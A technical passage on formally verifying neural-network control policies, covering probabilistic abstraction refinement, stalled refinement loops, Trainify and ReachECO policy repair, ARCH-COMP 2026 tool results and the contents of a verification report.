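
The program starts with a limit of 0. When it confirms a violation, it raises the limit in steps of, say, 0.05 until the lower bound no longer exceeds the limit. When it proves the current limit using the model, it lowers the limit in the same way. It keeps all the predicates it has found and stops when the two bounds are at most 0.05 apart.

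For the robot, the first model gives an upper bound of 0.6. A single collision path refutes the limit of 0, which raises both the lower bound and the limit to 0.3. The second path appears to break this limit too, but the two paths have no common starting state. Splitting on the load lowers the upper bound to 0.3, which equals the lower bound, so the search ends.

This search is often not much slower than testing a single limit. For a policy with 4 blocks, proving a limit of 0.2 took 7,130 seconds directly and 7,553 seconds as part of the search. The direct test can be much faster if the limit is far above the true value. For another policy, it proved a limit of 0.5 in 399 seconds, compared with 1,145 for the search. But for a third policy, the direct test of 0.5 ran out of time or memory, while the search proved it in 2,056 seconds.

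### Results on 32 instances

Vinzent and colleagues ran the search on 32 instances, with the same time and memory limits as in 2023. They changed the three planning problems so that random events could cause failures. Blocks may drop onto the table, tiles may slide to an unsafe position, and a truck with more than one package may drop one. Because of these changes, high failure probabilities don't contradict the safety proofs in the last section.

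The search finished on 16 of the 32. These are some of the intervals, where "filter" means that the policy chooses only among the possible actions:

| Policy, neurons per layer | Filter | Failure probability | Time | Share spent on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, ignores costs, 64 | No | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 s | 0% |
| 4 blocks, considers costs, 32 | No | 0.27 to 0.28 | 1,145 s | 34% |
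| 4 blocks, considers costs, 32 | Yes | 0.17 to 0.44 | Not finished | 97% |
| 6 blocks, ignores costs, 32 | No | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 s | 0% |
| 8 blocks, ignores costs, 32 | No | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 s | 0% |
| 8-puzzle, ignores costs, 64 | Yes | 0.95 to 1 | 9,630 s | 100% |
| Transport, 16 | No | 0.10 to 1 | Not finished | 0% |

Ten of the 16 finished searches ended with a lower bound of 0.95 or more, so those policies are almost certain to fail in the worst case. Showing that a policy is acceptably safe requires an upper bound below 1. The program found one for only nine of the 32 instances, and eight of those involve 4 blocks. So far, the method is better at exposing bad policies than at certifying good ones, though this may partly reflect how bad the test policies are.

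Counterexample analysis took more than half of the time on six instances, five of which didn't finish. The main cause was usually the number of paths. The program collected more than 10,000 paths on eight instances, and six of those instances had a filter. Of the 13 instances with a filter, nine didn't finish. In Transport, almost all of the analysis time went to checking whether the policy could take individual paths.

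Ten other searches got no further than an interval of 0.10 to 1, but counterexample analysis took at most 21% of the time in each. Most of the remaining time presumably went into building the abstract model, which requires a great many tests of the network. The probabilities add little to that work because each action has only a few random outcomes.

Vinzent and colleagues also translated the policies for five general probabilistic model checkers: Storm, PRISM, ePMC, Modest and PET. Only one run finished, in which Storm solved an instance with 6 blocks in 180 seconds. The new program solved it in less than 80. Storm, PRISM and PET don't accept real-valued variables, so their version of the network used rounded numbers, and Storm's result isn't a guarantee about the original policy. As with nuXmv, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the abstraction.

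### When the policy itself is random

Some policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) verify such policies in environments that respond predictably. The environments have continuous states, so each abstract state contains infinitely many concrete ones, and the policy may brake with probability 0.7 in one and 0.9 in another. Bacci and Parker therefore use an *interval Markov decision process*, which gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

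Solving the model gives the highest probability of failure within k steps for any probabilities inside the ranges. This is an upper bound on the true value, but it can combine probabilities that never occur together. Suppose a car crashes if it accelerates twice in a row. Within one group of states, the policy accelerates with probability 0.1 in some states and 0.3 in the others, and each kind always leads to the other. The true probability of a crash within two steps is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, but the model's bound is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

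The refinement doesn't use counterexamples. It splits an abstract state if the range for any action is wider than a chosen threshold:

1. Run the network on 1,000 random states in the group. If their probabilities already differ by more than the threshold, split the group.
2. Otherwise, bound the network's output over the whole group with mixed-integer programming, and split the group if the resulting range is too wide.
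3. To split, try cuts parallel to the group's sides and choose the one that best separates states with high and low probabilities for the action.

This puts the detail where the policy's behaviour varies most, which may be far from any failure.

The shape of the abstract states also affects the bound on the failure probability. For a bouncing ball that a paddle must keep in motion for 20 steps, octagons gave a bound of 0 in 33 minutes, while rectangles gave 0.63 in 30 minutes. Both runs saved time by merging new abstract states into earlier ones that contained them. Without merging, rectangles gave 0.006 in 91 minutes. For a car following another over 7 steps, the bound ranged from 0.62 in 29 minutes to 0.031 in 152 minutes, depending on the settings. For an inverted pendulum over 6 steps, the bound was 0.057 after about 70 minutes. These were typically the largest numbers of steps that Bacci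 and Parker could check within three hours.

They give no lower bounds and note that the corresponding minimum over the ranges isn't a valid one. An upper bound of 0.62 therefore doesn't prove that the car is dangerous, and the bound of 0.031 for the same car suggests that most of the 0.62 came from the model.

The paper's formula for the upper bound on an action's probability is probably misprinted and needs checking before anyone relies on these bounds. The calculation should combine the highest possible score for that action with the lowest possible scores for the others, but the printed formula uses 1 minus the lowest score for the others. If two actions always score 0, each has probability 0.5, but this formula gives an upper bound of about 0.27. Checking the published code could confirm the misprint.

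### Counterexamples with loops

Listing paths separately is wasteful if they differ only in how often they go round a loop. In the system that fails with probability 0.01 at each step, 299 paths are needed to exceed a total probability of 0.95, and in all of them the system continues for a while and then fails. Han and colleagues summarise such sets with regular expressions, and Vinzent and colleagues suggest compact representations of this kind to handle their large path sets.

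*A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) uses a small Markov decision process as the counterexample instead of a list of paths. A *Markov decision process* is a system with both random outcomes and open choices. The counterexample also includes a record of which abstract state each of its states stands for. Because it can contain loops, a counterexample for the system above needs only a state that repeats and a failure state.

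Some requirements cannot be refuted by any finite set of paths. For example, a system can eventually fail with probability 1, violating the requirement that this probability be less than 1, even though any finite set of its failing paths has a total probability below 1. Other requirements need a counterexample that includes more than one choice. Suppose one choice leads to A with probability 3/4 and to B with probability 1/4, and another choice does the reverse. The requirement is that either the probability of A is below 3/4 for every choice, or the probability of B is. Refuting it takes both choices, because neither gives both A and B a probability of 3/4. For a simple limit on the probability of failure, one adversary (one way of resolving the choices) is enough.

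Finding the smallest such counterexample is NP-complete, but a simple polynomial-time procedure finds one in which every transition is needed for the violation. It deletes transitions one at a time and restores any whose removal makes the violation disappear.

To check the counterexample, Chadha and Viswanathan match each of its states with all the concrete states in the corresponding group, then repeatedly discard concrete states that can't reproduce the matched state's transitions with at least the same probabilities. If this empties a group or removes the concrete initial state, the counterexample is spurious. The refinement then splits groups according to which concrete states were still matched. One random transition can lead to several groups, so a single refinement may have to split all of them.

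They didn't implement the method, and their check goes through the concrete states one by one. Vinzent and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all the states in the planning problems above. Using counterexamples with loops there would require a version of the check that handles whole sets of states at once and includes the neural policy.

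## What to do when the loop does not finish

A refinement loop on a finite state space eventually runs out of merged states to separate, but on a continuous state space it can keep tightening the model forever without proving the property or finding a violation.

A small change to the worked example produces such a loop. Let runs start in [1.1, 2], where the policy is idle, so that x1 is at least 1.1²/4 = 0.3025. Then x2 = (1 − x1/2)² is at most 0.7203765625. Suppose any x2 above that maximum counts as bad, so the property holds with no margin. The loop bounds x²/4 from below with the tangent at 1.1 and from above with chords. After each round, it halves the piece that contains the counterexample's x1.

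| Round | Piece containing x1 | Worst counterexample in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 2] | (1.1, 0.3025, 0.8488) |
| 2 | [0, 1] | (1.1, 0.3025, 0.7731) |
| 3 | [0, 0.5] | (1.1, 0.3025, 0.7353) |
| 4 | [0.25, 0.5] | (1.1, 0.3025, 0.7230) |
| 5 | [0.25, 0.375] | (1.1, 0.3025, 0.7213) |
| 6 | [0.25, 0.3125] | (1.1, 0.3025, 0.7205) |
| 7 | [0.28125, 0.3125] | (1.1, 0.3025, 0.7204) |

A chord is exact only at the endpoints of its piece, and repeated halving never puts an endpoint at 0.3025, so in exact arithmetic this loop never stops. If the limit were 0.73, the loop would find a proof in round 4. Splitting at the counterexample's own x1 would also end the loop immediately, but this doesn't work for every system.

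The margin largely determines how many pieces are needed. Over a piece of width w, the chord is at most w²/16 above the curve. Getting this gap below a margin m takes about 1/(2√m) equal pieces on [0, 2], which is 5 pieces for a margin of 0.01, 50 for 0.0001 and 500 for 0.000001.

Better refinement can't always make the loop finish. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) prove that no algorithm can settle every property over unlimited time, though one can always settle a property over a fixed number of steps if the whole system is piecewise linear.

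### Recognising a stall

The table shows the most obvious symptom, a series of almost identical counterexamples. The number of pieces or predicates also keeps growing, and solver times rise until a single query uses up the remaining time. A loop that is about to succeed can look the same, so it helps to log how far each counterexample exceeds the limit.

If this excess shrinks towards zero, the property probably holds with a thin margin. If it levels off above zero, either the system is unsafe or the loop is refining the wrong part of the model. In the earlier example x' = x + c, the model wrongly lets the constant wind c change at every step, so splitting the range of x more finely will never remove the trace (0, 1, 0). When the excess levels off, running a falsifier and rechecking the links between steps are more useful than another round of refinement.

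Setting a time limit in advance is sensible. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a loop that stops at a preset maximum time and counts the attempt as unsuccessful. For a safety property, the verdict when time runs out is "undecided".

### What can change, and what the claim becomes

| Change | When it makes sense | What a proof then establishes |
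|---|---|---|
| A more exact query | Only a few paths or a small part of the model remain in doubt | The original claim |
| A shorter horizon | The task ends, or another system takes over | No violation in the first k steps |
| Fewer starts or conditions | Operators can keep the system out of the difficult region | Safety from the remaining starts, under the remaining conditions |
| A weaker property | The original limit was stricter than necessary | The weaker limit |
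| A different policy | Retraining is cheap, or the policy behaves erratically in the difficult region | The original claim, for the new policy |

**A more exact query** is worth trying first because it leaves both the claim and the policy unchanged. whiRL 2.0 does this when it restores all the dropped inputs. Hosseini and colleagues first compute quick bounds, which can give "true" or "unknown", and then use an exact mixed-integer encoding, which can give "true" or "false". In their small example of a network with memory, the quick bounds allow an output of up to 3 after three steps, but the exact encoding shows that the output is always 0.

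The quick bounds also speed up the exact stage, because they show which neurons can't switch. For a simulated lunar lander, a ten-step query took 396 to 553 seconds with the bounds and 1,392 to 2,241 seconds without them. This stage is exact only for the piecewise-linear model that Hosseini and colleagues substituted for the lander's trigonometric dynamics, so neither a positive nor a negative answer automatically carries over to the real dynamics.

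**A shorter horizon** usually saves a lot of time, since computation time tends to rise steeply with each step. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) call a policy "certified safe to horizon H" if no computed set touches the unsafe region in the first H steps. They set H to infinity if the states computed for one step all lie within those of the step before. The original worked example meets this condition at x2, whose range lies within that of x1. This condition is worth checking before giving up on an infinite horizon.

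**Restricting the starting states** can shrink the claim much more than it seems to. In the 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between closed-loop verifiers, the tool JuliaReach couldn't prove that a quadrotor reaches its target height and stays there. Sasaki and colleagues report that it succeeded after each of six starting variables was limited to a hundredth of its original range. The proof therefore covers a trillionth of the original volume of starting states.

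If the set of initial states is split into pieces, the proofs for individual pieces together cover their union. The report can list any pieces that remain unproved, and a falsifier can focus its search on them.

**Weakening the property** is easier to justify with a systematic search for the strictest limit that still holds. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) calls such limits *breakpoints* and finds them by binary search, running the verifier at each step. In its example, a policy's output should be above 0, but the verifier can at first prove only that it is above −5, and after more training that it is above −2.

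With a loose environment model, a breakpoint depends on the model as well as the policy. In the worked example, the verifier proves x2 ≤ 1 after the first repair, although the true maximum is about 0.766. Someone also has to explain why the weaker limit is acceptable in operation, since the verifier's ability to prove it doesn't make it acceptable.

### Trainify: one action for each abstract state

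A new policy can be easier to verify as well as safer. Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify*, presented in 2022 a training method that builds the abstraction into the policy. They divide the state space into boxes and give the network the lower and upper limits of the current box instead of the exact state. The network therefore chooses the same action everywhere in a box. The loop is as follows:

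1. Train the policy on the current boxes.
2. For each reachable box, run the network once and compute an interval box around all possible next states. Allow a transition to every abstract state that this box overlaps.
3. Check the properties with an ordinary model checker, and stop if they all hold.
4. Otherwise, split the boxes where a property fails and resume training on the finer boxes.

This removes the policy-caused failures that Vinzent and colleagues have to repair, and the verifier no longer has to reason about the network's neurons.

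Spurious transitions remain in the environment model. Suppose a version of the worked example has the boxes [0, 1) and [1, 2], and training produces a push of 0.5 in the first box and none in the second. The state 2 moves to 1, which is still in the second box, so the model contains a run that stays in that box forever. In reality, the next state after 1 is 0.25, which is in the first box. Splitting the second box at 1.5 removes the false run.

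Jin and colleagues refine without checking whether a counterexample is real, arguing that the check is difficult because the abstract start state doesn't identify the concrete start. But each box on the path has a fixed action, so an exact check would need only the dynamics, and replaying a few starts would take very little compute. Skipping the check adds rounds of training, though Jin and colleagues argue that the finer boxes also improve the policy.

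The loop splits only the variables that appear in the property, to limit the number of boxes. In one task, an underpowered car must drive up a hill, and the property is that its position eventually passes a certain point. The loop then splits positions but never velocities, so it can stall if the velocity ranges are too wide. Retraining can also change the action in any box, including those that caused no trouble before. The argument that the loop must finish on a finite state space therefore doesn't apply, even though each round has finitely many boxes.

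The model may also be unsound, because Jin and colleagues compute the limits of the next states with a general numerical optimiser. If the optimiser misses the true maximum, the model omits real transitions. Their printed example understates the highest next velocity for positions from 0 to 0.2, velocities from 0 to 0.02 and an action of 0.001. They give 0.0165, but their formula gives about 0.0189 at position 0.2 and velocity 0.02. This may only be an error in the text, but guaranteed interval bounds would be safer.

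### What Trainify costs

Jin and colleagues trained ten policies for six control tasks and checked 16 combinations of policy and property. All 16 passed. For comparison, they trained ordinary policies and gave them to Verisig 2.0, a reachability tool. It verified 8 of the 16 combinations, returned "unknown" for 2 and didn't support the properties in the other 6. Simulations found violations in three of the 16 combinations for the ordinary policies and in none for Trainify's. These are some of the results, where B1 and B2 are small nonlinear control problems:

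| Task and hidden layers | Verification, Trainify | Verification, ordinary policy | Reward, Trainify | Reward, ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 2 × 16 | 27 s | 46 s | −112 | −116 |
| Mountain car, 2 × 200 | 29 s | 3,709 s | −110 | −111 |
| B1, 2 × 20 | 89 s | 4.6 s | −120 | −120 |
| B2, 2 × 20 | 1.2 s | unknown | −29 | −26 |
| Cart and pole, 3 × 64 | 3,266 s | not supported | 500 | 500 |
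| TORA, 3 × 200 | 1,242 s | 6,829 s | 50 | 50 |

Trainify's clearest advantage is that the size of the network hardly affects verification time. Verifying the cart and pole took almost an hour even with a small network, so the number of boxes and the time needed to compute the dynamics still affect verification time.

Of the ten policies, four earned a higher reward than their ordinary counterparts, four earned the same, and two, both on B2, earned about 12% less. Jin and colleagues attribute the differences to floating-point errors, which seems unlikely for gaps of this size. The ordinary B2 policies also repeatedly failed to reach their target in simulation, so their higher reward is a weak reason to prefer them.

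Training took 3% longer per round for the smaller mountain-car network and about twice as long for the larger TORA network. The tables don't give the number of rounds, so the total training time is unknown.

### Other ways to change the policy

Yang and colleagues object that Trainify requires a special network structure and learns slowly from single counterexamples. Their method keeps the ordinary network and changes the reward so that penalties are larger for states further inside the forbidden region. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes a simpler remedy of adding several points around each counterexample to the training data. This should help against repeated, nearly identical counterexamples, because the policy can't pass by adjusting its response at just one point.

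Another option is to train on the verifier's bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* notes that these bounds are differentiable, so training can tighten them directly, and that the resulting models can be much easier to verify.

Retraining may introduce new failures, so Kresse and colleagues repair the policy locally. Like Trainify, their method ReachECO works with policies that choose one action per cell. When a computed set reaches the unsafe region, ReachECO searches for other actions that keep the set out of it. If there are none, it goes back one step and searches again, since the action that made the failure unavoidable may have come much earlier. The repaired policy differs from the original only in the cells that ReachECO changed.

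Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, either with a certified policy or with "unknown". The reachable sets are over-approximations, so some repairs may be made for failures that can't occur. Such repairs don't weaken the proof, but they may replace an action that was better for the task.

### How current tools divide their results

Sasaki and colleagues compare four tools on the 12 benchmarks of ARCH-COMP 2026, some of which have several instances. A result is "verified" if the computed reachable set satisfies the requirement, "falsified" if the tool found a violating run, and "unknown" otherwise.

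| Tool | Instances listed | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The low numbers in the last column understate how often the tools fail to reach a clear result. JuliaReach's results omit one of the two navigation controllers, which it couldn't verify. CORA's "verified" for the cart and pole applies to starting ranges cut to 40% of their width, which leaves under 3% of the volume. JuliaReach's quadrotor result, also for a reduced set, is listed as "unknown". The table marks the immrax result for a satellite-like attitude controller as "falsified", but the accompanying text describes it as verified.

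In the double pendulum problem, one controller has to keep two linked pendulums within given angles and speeds for one second. CORA returned "unknown" after about 6 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting region into 225 pieces and proved the property in 67 seconds, while JuliaReach needed 72 pieces and 825 seconds. CORA's "unknown" was therefore not evidence of a fault in the controller. A second controller has a stricter requirement and violates it from the corner of the starting region where all four variables are 1.3. All three tools proved that this controller fails.

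In the spacecraft docking problem, a spacecraft has to stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches another craft. No tool has proved this for the full set of starting states. In CORA's analysis, the simulated runs look stable, but the computed reachable set grows uncontrollably. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of each starting velocity.

Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit, but a thin margin probably contributes too. At the nearest permitted starting position, the highest permitted speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so a bound that is 2% too loose fails before the craft moves. Halving the velocities lowers the highest permitted speed there to 0.198.

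The navigation benchmark shows how much the policy can affect verification time. Its two controllers have the same architecture and task, but one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified that one in 2.3 seconds and the other in 412 seconds.

Verdicts can also differ because the tools analyse different systems. On the single pendulum, three tools verified a controller that updates its action every 0.05 seconds, while immrax falsified a version that reacts continuously, so both verdicts can be right.

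### Present limits of scale

No network in the competition has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and no controller has more than 12 inputs. In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues call scalability the main bottleneck for multi-step verification and also note a lack of standard multi-step benchmarks. The ARCH-COMP suite partly meets that need, but Sasaki and colleagues still distribute its requirements as plain text and would like a common machine-readable format.

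Policies with memory add another source of spurious counterexamples. If the verifier lets the memory take any value within a range, that range may include contents that no history of observations could produce. Marzari and colleagues note that standard methods cannot recognise these. Hosseini and colleagues avoid the problem for short runs by following the memory exactly from the first step. Transformers are even harder to verify because their attention mechanism doesn't fit the piecewise-linear encodings that many verifiers use.

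### What to put in the verification report

A one-word verdict is of little use to anyone who has to decide whether to deploy the policy. The report should contain at least the following:

- **The versions of everything.** This includes the policy's weights, the environment model, the verifier and its settings. The ARCH-COMP organisers run every tool from a stored software image on the same hardware, which is a good practice to copy.
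- **The assumptions.** These are the permitted starts, the disturbances, how often the policy acts, the arithmetic it uses and any behaviour that the model leaves out.
- **The property and the horizon.** If either is weaker than originally planned, the report should give the original too.
- **Every refinement, with its justification.** A reader should be able to see which constraint changed, which counterexample prompted it and why no real transition was lost.
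- **Every unresolved counterexample.** Each entry needs the trace, the result of the replay, the step at which the two diverge and what the exact check returned before it stopped.

For the original worked example, the refinement entry would read, "Replaced z ≤ x on [0, 4] with z ≤ x/2 on [0, 2] and z ≤ 1.5x − 2 on [2, 4], after the spurious trace (2, 2, 2). This is sound because a chord of a convex curve never lies below the curve." The verdict would be "x2 < 1.5 proved for all starts in [1, 2], for exact arithmetic".

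For the loop at the start of this section, the verdict after seven rounds would be "undecided". The report would list the trace (1.1, 0.3025, 0.7204), note that it exceeds the limit by about 0.00005, and add that the replay ends exactly on the limit, which the property allows. It could also state that the seventh model proves x2 never exceeds 0.7205.
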